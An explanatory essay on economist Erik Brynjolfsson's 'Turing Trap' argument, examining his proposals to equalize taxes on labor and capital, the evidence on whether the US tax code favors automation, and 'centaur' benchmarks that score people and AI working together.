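# Erik Brynjolfsson's policy proposals against the Turing Trap: taxes and incentives for augmentation

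## What does Brynjolfsson propose, and what problem is it meant to solve?

Erik Brynjolfsson is an economist at Stanford University, where he directs the Digital Economy Lab. He studies how information technology changes productivity and business, and he has advised the US Congress on AI and work since at least 2019.

Brynjolfsson's policy proposals come mainly from *The Turing Trap* (2022), an essay in *Dædalus*, the journal of the American Academy of Arts and Sciences. In it, he argued that researchers, companies and governments all have too strong an incentive to build AI that replaces workers and too weak an incentive to build AI that extends what workers can do. The title refers to the test that Alan Turing proposed in 1950, which a machine passes if nobody can tell its answers from a person's. Brynjolfsson thinks this kind of imitation became the working goal of thousands of engineers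 and entrepreneurs, and that it is the wrong goal for most of them. He wants to change the taxes, training subsidies and research targets that push them toward it.

### Automation, augmentation and the trap

Automation uses a machine to do a task that a person was doing, while augmentation uses one to let people do more, or do things they could not do before. Economists call an automating machine a substitute for labor and an augmenting machine a complement to it, meaning that it makes an hour of human work worth more. For example, an employer will pay far more for a worker with a bulldozer than for one with a shovel, but a bulldozer that drives itself lowers the driver's wage.

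Both kinds of machine raise labor productivity, the value of output per hour worked. If the labor needed for a given output fell toward zero, productivity would rise toward infinity, but workers might still get none of the gain. Brynjolfsson writes that no economic law ensures that everyone shares in growth. As long as people are needed for production, they can bargain for a share of what they help to make and for a say in politics. Once they are no longer needed, their incomes depend on the decisions of whoever controls the machines.

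Brynjolfsson calls the situation the Turing Trap when this dependence has become permanent, an equilibrium where "those without power have no way to improve their outcomes". A fully automated country could pay all its citizens a generous income and still be in the trap, because they could do little to resist if the payments shrank.

Brynjolfsson also believes that automation offers smaller gains than augmentation. He imagines that Daedalus, the craftsman of Greek legend, had built machines to do every job in Greece 3,500 years ago. The Greeks would have had endless leisure and free pottery, but their health and living standards would have been far below today's, because most of the value created since then comes from goods that even ancient kings did not have. New goods also create new work. He cites research by David Autor and colleagues that found 60 percent of people now work in occupations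 that did not exist in 1940, and he notes that the number of pilots grew even as jet engines made each pilot vastly more productive.

The Greek example, however, assumes that the machines do only what Greeks of the time could already do. Machines that replaced inventors as well as potters would also invent new goods. The example is therefore good evidence against copying today's tasks but much weaker evidence against automation in general. Brynjolfsson warns that the reassuring history of wages and pilots may not repeat, because the technologies now under development differ from the older ones.

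### Why an unregulated market would automate too much

Brynjolfsson argues that markets won't necessarily lead firms to choose augmentation, even if it creates more value, because AI violates two of the conditions behind the first fundamental theorem of welfare economics. According to that theorem, when certain conditions hold, market prices lead to an outcome in which nobody can gain unless somebody else loses. One condition is that the range of things an economy can produce is fixed, but innovation changes that range. Another is that there are no externalities, meaning costs or benefits of a decision that fall on people other than those who make it.

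This means we can't presume that the market gets it right, but it doesn't show which way the market errs. Inventors rarely capture the full value of what they invent, so a market might well supply too little of both kinds of AI. That wouldn't explain a tilt toward automation, which Brynjolfsson instead attributes to what happens to people who lose their work.

A firm deciding whether to replace an employee compares the cost of the machine with the employee's wage. It doesn't count the damage that unemployment does to a family or a town. Suppose a machine would save the firm $5,000 a year, but the layoff would cost the neighbors, the local hospital and the police $8,000. The firm would automate, and society would be $3,000 worse off. Brynjolfsson's examples of these harms are alcoholism, crime and opioid abuse. He also points to what the economists Anne Case and Angus Deaton call "deaths of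 despair", those from suicide, drugs and drink, which had helped lower American life expectancy.

Brynjolfsson doesn't estimate the size of this externality, and without an estimate nobody can say how much automation is too much. Every layoff also creates the same externality, whether the cause is a robot, a cheaper import or a change in fashion, so it is an argument for favoring employment in general. He does link the externality to technology by naming changes in the use of technology as the biggest single reason why less educated Americans fell behind, ahead of trade.

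He also argues that for most of history, businesses ran on know-how in people's heads, and no one person could know enough to run even a medium-sized firm. Knowledge therefore had to be spread among many people, which spread economic power too. A worker's know-how is also inalienable, meaning that nobody can take it from her and she cannot legally sign it over. But a company can own digital knowledge, copy it, sell it and concentrate it in one place.

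Brynjolfsson explains why ownership matters so much with the theory of incomplete contracts, which Sanford Grossman, Oliver Hart and John Moore developed in the 1980s. Because no contract can foresee everything, the parties sometimes have to bargain over what it left open, and whoever controls an asset the business needs has more bargaining power. For example, an insurance adjuster who is the only person able to judge a certain kind of claim can ask for a raise or object to a new policy, and her employer has to listen because she might leave. If the company trains a model on her past decisions and it performs as well as she did, her threat to leave no longer gives her any bargaining power. Brynjolfsson says that putting knowledge into machines makes a concentration of power possible but not inevitable.

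A shift in bargaining power is not inefficient in itself, since the owner gains what the adjuster loses. Brynjolfsson argues that it harms society through politics, because people who gain economic power tend to gain political power too, and can then block any attempt to correct the imbalance. This step turns an ordinary dispute over who gets what into a trap, but he offers the least evidence for it. He cites a remark about democracy and concentrated wealth attributed to the judge Louis Brandeis, and the recent history of free trade.

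### Why he does not rely on redistribution afterwards

Brynjolfsson doubts that a fully automated economy would share its output widely, though he grants that it could in principle. The standard answer would be to let firms automate as they please, tax the winners and compensate the losers. His doubt comes from the history of trade policy, where economists recommended a similar bargain. They argued for as much free trade as possible because it would make countries richer, and they acknowledged that some workers, industries and regions would lose. Governments were supposed to compensate the losers out of the gains, but the winners grew powerful and broke that part of the agreement. Many workers ended up worse off, and the resentment helped to bring in tariffs that economists had opposed for decades.

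The comparison is a fair warning about promises to compensate people later, but it is harder to judge how closely it fits AI. People who lost factory jobs to imports were a minority concentrated in particular places, and most other workers were needed as much as before. Under very wide automation, the losers would be a majority, with more votes than the displaced factory workers had but much less economic leverage. Brynjolfsson's conclusion holds if leverage matters more than votes. He gives reasons to fear that it does, but he doesn't prove it.

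Brynjolfsson also supports redistribution. He believes everyone has a moral claim to a share of the gains from automation, and he would expand the earned income tax credit, which tops up the incomes of low-paid workers. But he argues that policy should first keep people needed in production, because they can then defend their share instead of depending on generosity.

### How three groups favor replacement

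Market forces are only part of the problem, because technologists, businesspeople and policymakers also contribute to it. Copying a human ability is a convenient project for researchers because people's ability to do the task proves that it is possible and useful. A professor is then spared the hard work of finding a goal that is new, worthwhile and achievable for a graduate student.

Managers find replacement convenient because they can swap a machine into a single task and measure the savings without rethinking the rest of the business. Labor is the largest cost at almost every company, and many investors like firms that can grow without hiring. Brynjolfsson argues that if Jeff Bezos had merely put robot cashiers into existing bookstores, costs would have dropped a little. Amazon instead changed how people find and buy books, and the gain was far larger.

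Finally, policymakers tax work more heavily than equipment, so a company without employees sends the government much less money than an equally profitable company with employees.

### The remedies

Brynjolfsson scatters his proposals through the essay. Put together, they come to five:

- Governments should tax income from labor and income from capital equally, or treat wages more favorably.
- They should use broad incentives that nudge everyone toward augmentation, and should not try to prescribe or ban particular technologies.
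- They should provide education and training themselves or subsidize companies that do, because a firm that trains its workers may lose them to a competitor.
- Researchers should replace the Turing Test and the thinking behind it with benchmarks for systems that achieve what no human could achieve alone.
- Societies should build political and economic institutions strong enough to withstand the growing power of AI.

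Brynjolfsson prefers broad incentives because he admits that the distinction between automation and augmentation is hard to apply. Most technologies both replace and assist workers, depending on how people use them, and he thinks it unlikely that officials could sort them in advance. He compares his approach to a carbon tax, which rewards every way of cutting emissions without the government having to choose among them. The comparison is a little generous to his proposal. A carbon tax works because inspectors can measure carbon, but there is no agreed measure of augmentation, and a tax break for wages rewards all employment, whether or not technology augments the worker.

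The proposal on institutions is the vaguest of the five. Brynjolfsson does not name an institution or say what powers it should have, although the trap is named for the danger of concentrated power.

Brynjolfsson wants to "eliminate or reverse the excess incentives" for automation, not to "slow down technology". Eliminating the excess that the tax code creates would mean taxing labor and capital equally, and firms would then still automate wherever it was profitable. But if his account of the market is right, they would automate too much, because they would still ignore the harm to families and towns. Correcting for that harm requires reversing the incentives, with a tax code that favors wages. Brynjolfsson recognizes this and says the wider benefits of shared prosperity could justify it, but he firmly commits only to equal treatment.

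### How the advice developed, 2019 to 2026

Brynjolfsson proposed much of the tax program before he wrote about the Turing Trap. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Work*, his written testimony to Congress in September 2019, he asked for comparable tax rates on capital and labor, a larger earned income tax credit, and as much encouragement for investment in people as in equipment (Brynjolfsson, 2019). He suggested funding lower taxes on work with carbon taxes and other taxes on activities that harm third parties. He also wanted corporate governance rules to recognize workers as stakeholders alongside stockholders, an idea missing from the 2022 essay.

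All this came under one of five headings, and the others were education, federal research, skilled immigration and support for entrepreneurs. MIT IDE's *Erik Brynjolfsson Goes to Washington* (2019) quotes him telling the House science committee at the hearing that they faced "a major restructuring of work" rather than an imminent end of work.

The testimony included no plan to steer the technology itself. Brynjolfsson largely took the direction of AI as given and asked how Americans could adapt. He said schools, for instance, should concentrate on creativity, teamwork, persuasion and care, because machines could not match people in these areas. He expected humans to keep their lead in most tasks for decades.

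*Policy Strategies for Harnessing the Productivity Potential of AI in the U.S.*, a policy brief that Brynjolfsson, Benzell and Rock (2021) wrote for Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), addressed a different problem, slow growth. US productivity grew 2.8 percent a year in the decade to 2005 but 1.3 percent a year between 2006 and 2019, and they estimated the output lost by 2019 at $4.2 trillion. Their main explanation was that a technology like AI raises productivity only after years of spending on new skills and ways of organizing work. They recommended research grants and tax credits, better schools and universities, more skilled immigration, and fewer legal barriers to starting a business or changing jobs, such as clauses that forbid employees to join a competitor.

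The later argument appears in the brief only in passing. Brynjolfsson and colleagues complained that corporations were developing technologies barely more efficient than the workers they replaced, and near the end they urged the government to "correct the subsidy" that favors capital-intensive automation over the invention of new tasks for labor. A year later, correcting that subsidy had become central to his case, and he had replaced the proposals on immigration and entrepreneurship with ones on benchmarks and institutions. His proposals changed because he was now concerned with who holds power rather than with slow growth. General research tax credits can address slow growth, but they don't help with the distribution of power because they speed up automation as readily as augmentation.

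By 2026 other economists were discussing a compute tax, a levy on the computing power used to train or run AI. According to PYMNTS's *A New Idea Is Gaining Ground* (2026), Brynjolfsson told the *Wall Street Journal* in May that companies that replace workers with machines already pay less tax in total, and that fixing this imbalance could work better than a new tax. PYMNTS paraphrases the remark, in which he favors this fix but does not rule out a compute tax. The same month, SCSP's *Preliminary Findings Task Force Report* (2026) listed him as a member of a task force on AI and the workforce whose chairs included senators Mike Rounds, a Republican, and Mark Warner, a Democrat.

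In July, he and three colleagues organized a public statement that more than 200 economists and AI researchers, including 16 Nobel laureates, had signed by its release (Stanford Digital Economy Lab, *We Must Act Now*, 2026). Within days, nearly 2,000 people had signed (Axios, *Top economists issue warning on AI's implications*, 2026). The signatories warned that AI might become radically more powerful within ten years and transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did. That timeline is much shorter than the decades of human advantage Brynjolfsson foresaw in 2019, but his comment on the statement ended with the same words as his 2022 essay, a call for prosperity "for the many, not just the few". The signatories call for incentives, guardrails and institutions that steer AI toward complementing people, but they don't specify which. As Lichtenberg (2026) observed in *‘We are driving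 in the fog’*, the statement is not a policy platform, which may be why so many people signed it.

Brynjolfsson was more specific in an August interview with the *Washington Post*, which Slashdot's *Stanford Economist Now Believes an AI Job Apocalypse Is Unlikely* (2026) quotes at length. He said tax policy was "very skewed toward favoring capital versus labor", so that the federal government was in effect guiding managers to replace workers with machines. He also predicted far more capable AI by 2030, faster productivity growth and an unemployment rate within its historical range. This forecast is compatible with the trap, because people can have jobs and still lose the power to bargain over them. He was already worried about young workers, however, and warned that companies that stop hiring beginners will later lack experienced staff. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab had announced that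 month that it saw no widespread displacement, but that the employment gap it links to AI among young workers had widened to 19 percent.

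## Does the US tax code favor machines over workers, and what would equal treatment change?

Brynjolfsson begins his argument that governments encourage automation by imagining two companies that each use AI to earn $1 billion in profit. One employs a thousand people and the other employs nobody. Both owe corporate tax, but only the first also generates payroll tax, which funds Social Security and Medicare, and income tax from its workers. Brynjolfsson concludes that the second company pays "far less in total taxes".

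### Two claims in one example

Suppose the thousand workers earn $100,000 each. Each company owes 21 percent of its profit in corporate tax, or $210 million. The first company's $100 million of wages also generates $15.3 million in payroll tax, at 15.3 percent, and $10 million in income tax, at an average rate of 10 percent. The government collects $235.3 million from the first company and its workers and $210 million from the second, about 11 percent less. The gap would be wider at a more typical company, where wages are larger relative to profit. If the first company had ten thousand workers, it and its staff would pay $463 million.

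But the first company also creates more income. With a thousand workers, its profit, wages and share of the payroll tax add up to nearly $1.11 billion. The government takes 21.2 percent of that, compared with 21 percent at the company without workers. The second company generates less tax revenue mostly because it pays no wages to tax. That is a problem for the budget, but it doesn't show that a manager would save tax by replacing a worker.

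The manager's choice depends on how taxes change the cost of a worker relative to a machine that does the same job. Suppose a worker wants to take home $50,000 a year, and a $300,000 machine could do the work instead. The machine loses $42,000 of its value each year, and its owner wants an annual return of $13,000 after tax. Without taxes, the worker costs $50,000 and the machine $55,000, so the firm hires the worker. With a 25.5 percent tax on labor and a 5 percent tax on the machine's return, roughly the US rates, the firm must spend about $67,100 for the worker to keep $50,000. The machine costs about $55,700, so the firm buys it instead.

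Equal rates might not reverse that decision. If Congress raised the tax on the machine's return to 25.5 percent, the machine would cost about $59,500 and still be cheaper, because the tax applies only to the return, while a labor tax applies to the whole wage. If Congress instead cut the labor tax to 5 percent, the worker would cost about $52,600 and get the job. The outcome depends as much on the rate as on equal treatment, but Brynjolfsson doesn't specify a rate.

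### Top rates and the earned income tax credit

Brynjolfsson also cites the gap between the top federal tax rates on wages and capital income. Congress made the two equal in 1986, but by 2021 the top rate was 37 percent on wages and 20 percent on long-term capital gains, the profits from selling assets held for more than a year. Owners can also put off the tax until they sell, and if they die without selling, a rule called step-up in basis cancels it. If someone dies owning shares that have risen from $100,000 to $1 million, the heirs can sell them at once and owe nothing on the $900,000 gain.

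The law has changed little since then. Axios' *Don't count on AI to fix America's deficit problem* (2026) lists top rates of 37 percent on labor income and 23.8 percent on long-term capital gains. The second rate includes a 3.8 percent surtax on investment income that Brynjolfsson left out.

He also left out the corporate tax. Michel (2026), in *The AI Panic Is Producing Terrible Tax Ideas*, a critique from the libertarian Cato Institute, adds it to the tax shareholders pay. A company pays 21 cents on a dollar of profit, and its shareholders pay up to 23.8 percent of the remaining 79 cents, for a total of up to about 40 cents. The top rate on wages is 40.8 percent, so the gap almost disappears for a shareholder who pays in full. Many pay less because of deferral and step-up, and because, as Axios notes, retirement accounts and charitable endowments hold much of the country's capital.

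Brynjolfsson gives a larger earned income tax credit as an example of how to favor wages over capital. The government pays this credit through tax returns, mostly to parents with low earnings. Some of his opponents support the credit too. In *Increasing the Tax Burden on Capital Investment and Automation Hurts Workers*, Watson wants to reform it so that low-paid work pays better. The paper was written for the Tax Foundation, a research group that favors lower taxes on investment.

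The credit is an indirect defense against automation, though. It goes to the worker, so the employer's costs fall only if more people seek jobs and wages drop. It also does nothing for the better-paid office workers whose tasks AI can now do.

### How large is the tilt?

Brynjolfsson bases his main claim on *Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?* (2020), by Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo, economists at MIT and Boston University. They calculated effective tax rates, meaning the share of income that goes in tax after all deductions and allowances. They put the rate for labor at 25.5 percent, combining the payroll tax with an average income tax of about 10 percent and adjusting for benefits such as health insurance. The rate rises to 33.5 percent if one adds the public benefits that people give up when they find work.

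They calculated the effective tax rate on software and equipment by combining the taxes on companies, shareholders and lenders, then allowing for deductions. The rate was about 20 percent in 2000, 10 percent in the 2010s and 5 percent after the 2017 tax reform.

About half of the decline between 2000 and the 2010s came from more generous rules on depreciation. A company normally deducts the cost of a machine over several years, but bonus depreciation lets it deduct much or all of the cost in the first year. Congress introduced the bonus at 30 percent in 2002, and the 2017 reform raised it to 100 percent for a few years. In 2025, Congress made the 100 percent rate permanent, the opposite of what Brynjolfsson had recommended.

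MIT Stone Center's *How the US tax code incentivizes companies to replace workers with AI* (2026) gives 25.5 and 5 percent as the rates "today", but both numbers come from the 2020 paper. The 5 percent figure has held up well. Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner (2026), in *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?*, cite newer Congressional Budget Office estimates of around 6 percent for equipment over the coming decade. The rate for commercial buildings is about 21 percent, so the tax code favors machines and software rather than all capital.

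### The best rates, and what they would change

Acemoglu and colleagues next worked out which rates would leave people best off while raising the same revenue. They used an old rule of public finance, which is to tax most heavily whatever responds least. Economists measure the response as an elasticity of supply. The paper assumes that people work 0.7 percent more if they keep 1 percent more of their pay, and that savers supply 0.65 percent more capital if they keep 1 percent more of its return. With K for the tax rate on capital and L for the rate on labor, the best rates satisfy:

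K / (1 − K) = m / 0.65

L / (1 − L) = m / 0.7 − (1 − m) × 0.15

Here m, about 0.24, reflects how badly the government needs revenue. The 0.15 represents a flaw in the labor market. People who lose their jobs typically suffer a lasting drop in earnings of around 15 percent, which suggests that more people want to work at the going wage than employers hire. A lower labor tax offsets this. The resulting tax rates are 26.65 percent on capital and 18.22 percent on labor.

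Without the 0.15, both rates would be a little over 20 percent. The case for equal treatment therefore depends on the two elasticities being similar, and the flaw in the labor market is the reason to go further and favor wages. Brynjolfsson's argument centers on the harm that unemployment does to families and towns. Adding that harm to the same term of the formula would lower the labor rate further, but Acemoglu and colleagues only mention it and leave it out because it is hard to quantify.

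Moving to these rates from those of the 2010s would raise employment by 4.02 percent and the labor share, the part of national income that goes to workers, by 0.78 percentage points. The gain in welfare would equal a 0.38 percent rise in consumption. The gains would presumably be larger starting from today's 5 percent tax on equipment.

The labor share matters most for the Turing Trap, and even the best possible taxes would barely raise it. By the paper's figures, labor's share of private business income fell from 63 percent in 1980 to 56 percent in 2017. Those taxes would recover about a ninth of the loss. They would be good employment policy, but on their own they would restore little of the bargaining power that Brynjolfsson wants to protect.

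The choice of which tax to cut makes a bigger difference. Starting from the system of 2000, Acemoglu and colleagues compared reforms that would each cost the government 10.49 percent of its revenue:

| Reform | Employment | Capital stock | Net output | Cost per job |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cut the capital tax from 20% to 10%, as Congress did | +1.01% | +5.64% | +2.38% | $162,851 |
| Cut the labor tax from 25.5% to 21.09% | +3.56% | +1.14% | +2.83% | $45,954 |
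| Raise the capital tax to 26.65% and cut the labor tax to 18.22% | +5.06% | −2.19% | +2.83% | $32,378 |

Cutting capital taxes also created jobs, but each cost more than three times as much as a job created by cutting labor taxes, partly because cheaper machines replaced some workers.

### How fast does capital respond?

These results depend heavily on the elasticity of 0.65 for capital. Zwick (2020), in *Comments on "Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?"*, called it nonstandard because most economists believe capital responds more strongly than labor. He pointed to a study of an early round of bonus depreciation that estimated the elasticity at between 6 and 14.

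I did a rough calculation with the formula above, holding revenue constant. With an elasticity of 1.9, the highest long-run figure in the research that Acemoglu and colleagues cite, the best tax on capital would be about 13 percent, still more than double the current rate on equipment. With an elasticity of 6, the best rates would be about 5 percent on capital and about 28 percent on labor, so the present tax code would be close to ideal.

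Neither kind of evidence is very good. The high estimates probably overstate the response to a permanent tax, because they come from a temporary tax break that gave firms a reason to buy early. The low ones come from wealth taxes on small groups of rich households in places such as Denmark and Catalonia, and Zwick doubts that they apply to a whole economy. In the published discussion of the paper, Acemoglu replied that one firm may attract capital easily while total saving hardly changes. That seems right for a closed economy, but Lawrence Katz, another discussant, noted that capital can leave the United States, which would raise the elasticity. An elasticity between 1 and 2 seems more plausible than either 0.65 or 6, and in that range the code still favors equipment, but by less than the paper's estimate.

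### Does bonus depreciation cost jobs?

Zwick also thinks that the paper overstates the importance of bonus depreciation, which changes when a company takes its deductions but not how much it deducts. If a company taxed at 21 percent buys a $100,000 machine, the deductions save it $21,000 either way. If it has to spread them evenly over five years and the interest rate is 4 percent, those savings are worth about $19,400 today. Immediate deduction is therefore worth an extra $1,600, or 1.6 percent of the price, and few managers would replace a worker for that amount. But the benefit grows as interest rates rise, and rates were unusually low when Zwick wrote.

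Studies of employment show little sign of mass replacement of workers. Garrett, Ohrn and Suárez Serrato compared US counties where industries stood to gain a lot from bonus depreciation with counties where they stood to gain little. Investment rose 3.3 percent more in the first group and employment 2 percent more, while wages did not change. Zwick and James Mahon found that firms that bought more equipment because of the tax break also spent more on wages. But Tuzel and Zhang found that such firms hired more skilled workers and employed fewer unskilled ones, which is closer to what Brynjolfsson fears.

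None of this contradicts Acemoglu and colleagues, who also find that cheaper capital raised employment. They dispute whether it was a good use of the money, and a study of one tax break cannot show what a different one would have achieved. Their own comparison comes from a model. Olivier Blanchard, a former chief economist of the International Monetary Fund, said in the discussion that he was disappointed not to see more direct evidence that relative taxes affect how much firms automate.

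### The classic case against taxing capital

Brynjolfsson acknowledges in an endnote that favoring wages reverses a famous result from the 1980s. Christophe Chamley and Kenneth Judd separately concluded that the best long-run tax on capital income is zero.

Part of the reason is compounding. A dollar saved at 5 percent grows to $4.32 in 30 years. If a 30 percent tax cuts the return to 3.5 percent, it grows to only $2.81, so the saver loses 35 percent of what she could have spent. Over 60 years she loses 58 percent. A constant tax on returns therefore takes a larger share of her spending the longer she waits to spend. The tax also leads people to save less until the after-tax return is back where it was. Workers then have less equipment, so they produce and earn less, and they end up bearing a tax meant for the owners of capital.

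The second step requires capital to be extremely responsive in the long run, so it depends on the disputed elasticity. Acemoglu and colleagues add that the zero-tax result usually assumes the government can build up unlimited assets and later fund itself from the income. If the government must balance its budget each year, the ordinary formula applies and capital should bear some tax.

Bastani and Waldenström's *AI, Automation and Taxation* (2024) lists further reasons why economists have moved away from recommending a zero tax on capital. High taxes on wages discourage people from acquiring skills, and a wide gap between the tax rates on wages and capital gives business owners a reason to relabel their pay as profit. The Chamley–Judd argument is a good reason to keep capital taxes moderate, but it no longer justifies a rate near zero.

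### The objections of 2026

The most common objection is that the tax code already treats machines and workers equally. Muresianu, in *When Taxing AI, Don't Reinvent the Wheel*, another Tax Foundation article, points out that companies deduct wages in full in the year they pay them. The 2025 law merely extended the same treatment to equipment and other short-lived assets, and most long-lived assets are still treated less favorably.

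This is correct for the corporate tax. When a firm deducts a $100 machine at once, it saves $21 in tax, so the government has in effect paid 21 percent of the price. The government later takes 21 percent of what the machine earns. The owner's rate of return is the same as without the tax, and the corporate tax no longer affects the choice between the machine and a worker. If the firm borrows to buy the machine, the tax favors the machine, because the firm can also deduct the interest, within limits.

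The larger difference is the payroll tax. Michel accepts that it is an asymmetry but argues that workers bear it through lower take-home pay, so it does not make them more expensive to hire. In the earlier example, the worker would accept less than $50,000 and the firm would have no tax reason to buy the machine. The more of the tax workers bear, the less reason it gives firms to automate. But lower take-home pay also leads some people to work less, as Michel grants, and this is how job losses arise in the paper's model.

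Michel also argues that capital and labor bear roughly similar taxes overall. He cites average rates of 17 percent on labor and between the mid-20s and mid-30s on investment, far from the 5 percent that Acemoglu and colleagues report. Their figure is lower because it applies to a new machine that earns just enough to justify buying it, which is the relevant case for a manager deciding whether to automate. Very profitable investments face much higher rates, because immediate deduction doesn't shelter profits above the break-even point. Dynan and colleagues estimate a rate of about 28 percent on such profits for the richest fifth of households. The tax code can therefore favor automation in an ordinary warehouse while taxing a successful AI company quite heavily.

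Critics also deny that labor's share of income is falling. Muresianu puts labor's share of net income at around 70 percent since 1940, whereas Acemoglu and colleagues use gross business income, which includes the money spent on replacing worn-out equipment. Nobody can live on that money, so the net share better shows who gains. Bastani and Waldenström find that the net share has been stable in most rich countries since 1995, although it fell in the United States. The historical decline is therefore weaker evidence than supporters of reform suggest. But the tax code could favor machines even if labor's share were stable, and Brynjolfsson is mainly worried about what AI will do next.

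The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a technology think tank, calculates in *AI Is Not Going to Reduce Labor's Share of Income* that the labor share would have to drop from 57 to 52 percent in a single year before tax revenue fell at all. This calculation compares revenue with the year before, but it is more useful to compare it with what the same growth would have brought in had workers kept their share. John Iselin and Ryan Nunn of the Budget Lab at Yale made that comparison, summarized in TaxProf Blog's *How Potential AI Futures Would Play Out in the Current Tax System* (2026). In their scenario of rapid AI growth, federal revenue is up to $216 billion higher in 2030, but the gain would be about twice as large if labor's share held steady.

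ITIF argues more convincingly that higher taxes on capital would reduce investment and research while China is spending heavily on both. Dynan and colleagues, who are more open to such taxes, agree that they would slow investment and growth. In the last row of the table above, the capital stock shrinks by about 2 percent, but output still grows because more people work. This is the best reply to the objection, but it depends on the same disputed elasticity, and the model leaves out any effect on research.

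### Paying for lower taxes on work

Congress could avoid the damage to investment by cutting labor taxes and leaving capital taxes alone, but the lost revenue would be hard to absorb. About three quarters of federal tax revenue comes from labor, according to Brookings' *Future tax policy*. In the model of Acemoglu and colleagues, workers receive 56 percent of income and owners of capital receive 26 percent after depreciation, so each point cut from the labor tax requires adding about two points to the capital tax to keep revenue the same. The best rates in their model therefore cut the labor tax by 7 points but raise the capital tax by almost 17.

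Dynan and colleagues estimate that abolishing the payroll tax would cut the cost of employing people by roughly 15 percent. But Social Security and Medicare would then depend on general revenue, and retirees could no longer say they had earned their benefits by paying in. That connection has long protected both programs politically. An advantage of Brynjolfsson's choice, a larger earned income tax credit, is that it would preserve the connection, though it would still need funding. Brynjolfsson suggested carbon taxes, while Muresianu prefers a value-added tax, which people pay when they spend money, whether it came from wages or profits.

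Tax Policy Center's *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That's Already Here* supports Brynjolfsson's view that fixing how capital income is taxed would probably achieve more than a special tax on AI. The fix becomes more important if AI shifts income from workers to owners. In the most extreme scenario of Dynan and colleagues, AI adds one percentage point to annual productivity growth and all the extra income goes to capital. After 30 years, federal debt is lower than it would otherwise be by 49 percent of GDP. If highly paid workers shared in the extra income, the reduction would be 94 percent of GDP. A shift of income to capital would also make Brynjolfsson's reform easier to finance, since each point of tax on capital would raise more money and each point cut from the tax on labor would cost less.

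## Can research funding, benchmarks and business incentives steer AI toward augmentation?

Taxes influence which available machines a company buys. Brynjolfsson's other proposals concern which machines researchers build and how well workers can use them.

### Research money

Brynjolfsson wants more public money for research, but he doesn't ask the government to reserve any of it for augmentation in any of his main policy documents. In 2021, he and his colleagues proposed grants and tax credits for research of every kind, because companies avoid projects whose benefits go mostly to others. In the 2022 essay, he mentions research tax credits only as an analogy. They encourage research without prescribing the subject, and he wants incentives for augmentation to work the same way.

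This fits his doubt that officials can tell in advance which technologies will augment workers. But a research agency already chooses projects one by one. It could ask applicants to show that people do a task better with their system than without it, and so avoid having to classify the technology. The agency would need an accepted way to measure the improvement, and Brynjolfsson has worked more on that problem than on funding.

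### Centaur evaluations

Developers compare AI models on benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks with a scoring rule. Most benchmarks test the model alone. In 2022, Brynjolfsson called for benchmarks that would reward superhuman systems. He thought such systems were often easier to build than imitations of people, since machines could already scan billions of web pages but could not comfort a baby. However, a superhuman system may not need people. The chess program AlphaZero, one of his examples, plays without human help.

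Haupt and Brynjolfsson (2025) closed this gap in *AI Should Not Be An Imitation Game* with centaur evaluations, in which a person and an AI system solve a task together and receive a joint score. For example, they suggest having many people do a writing or coding task with different AI models, so that testers can compare the results.

The project's web page, Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI should not be an imitation game*, gives the score as a production function:

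Y = f(K, L)

Y is the team's performance, K is the computing budget and L is the number of minutes the person spends. Testers also measure the person alone, f(0, L), and the AI alone, f(K, 0). Suppose a programmer has an hour to fix ten bugs and can use either of two models:

| Bugs fixed | Programmer alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 4 | 6 | 9 |
| Model B | 4 | 8 | 8 |

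An ordinary benchmark ranks B first, while a centaur evaluation ranks A first. An hour of the programmer's time adds three fixed bugs with A and none with B. Economists call the gain from a little more human time the marginal product of labor, and this gain limits what an employer will pay for that time. A centaur evaluation therefore measures how much the person is still needed for a single task.

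Haupt and Brynjolfsson expect developers to improve whatever the benchmarks measure. A model that works alone gains little from asking good questions or explaining its answers so that users can catch mistakes. *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans* (Kulveit, Leech and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier study in which the most accurate AI was not always the best teammate, because people could not predict when a complex model would fail.

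*CentaurBench* (Wongchamcharoen, Gulati and colleagues, 2026) found a similar difference on seven realistic work tasks. Each model did the task itself and then wrote advice for a weaker model doing the same task. The best model at working alone was not the best adviser on five of the seven tasks. On three tasks, the weaker model did best with no advice at all. This supports the claim that the two abilities differ, but the advice went to another AI model, and a person might ignore bad advice or make better use of good advice.

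### Cost, variation and an AI that needs no help

The main practical objection to testing AI with people is the time and money it takes. A developer can run an automated benchmark overnight, while a study with people requires recruitment, payment and often ethical review. Kulveit and colleagues would use automated tests for early screening, simulated people for intermediate versions and real participants for systems close to release. They admit that simulated people probably show too little fatigue, bias and variety.

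People also differ, so results are harder to reproduce. Riedl and Weidmann, in *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, note that the effect of AI varies with the task, its difficulty and the user's skill. Testers can reduce this noise by having the same person work with and without the AI, and by recruiting enough people. Kulveit and colleagues outline a first test in which programmers fix real bugs from public software projects. The test would compare programmers alone, AI alone and two kinds of team, then check whether the programmers had become better or worse at working unaided.

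These answers are reasonable, but few people have acted on them. More than a year after the paper appeared, the Stanford Digital Economy Lab still described its own centaur evaluations as "currently being prepared". Upwork, a freelancing marketplace, has gone further. Its researchers cite the idea in *UpBench* (2025), and VentureBeat reports that in an Upwork experiment, each round of human feedback raised AI agents' completion rates by up to 17 percentage points on writing, translation and marketing jobs. The agents ran on 2025 models, so the gain may be smaller now.

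A harder problem arises when the AI alone does at least as well as the human-AI team. The cause may be a clumsy interface or an untrained user, which a designer can fix, or the person may have nothing left to add. *Cyborg evals*, a post on the forum LessWrong, suggests tracking the gap between the AI and the team over time to forecast when a field will become fully automated. The forecast would be a valuable warning, but it would not prevent the automation.

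If centaur evaluations rank models by the team's score, a developer can win with a model that fixes all ten bugs and leaves the programmer idle. Ranking by the person's contribution instead would let a developer win by making the AI worse on its own. Model A's programmer, for example, would appear to contribute four fixes instead of three if the model fixed only five bugs alone. Centaur evaluations are therefore more promising as a measurement than as an incentive. They also don't change the buyer's decision, since a company may prefer eight cheap repairs to nine that require an hour's wages.

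### Training

For business, Brynjolfsson proposes subsidizing training. Drawing on research with Prasanna Tambe and others, he estimates that a company may need to spend nine dollars on intangible human capital, such as new skills, for every dollar it spends on machine learning. These investments don't appear on a balance sheet. If he is right, most of the cost of adopting AI is in preparing people to use it.

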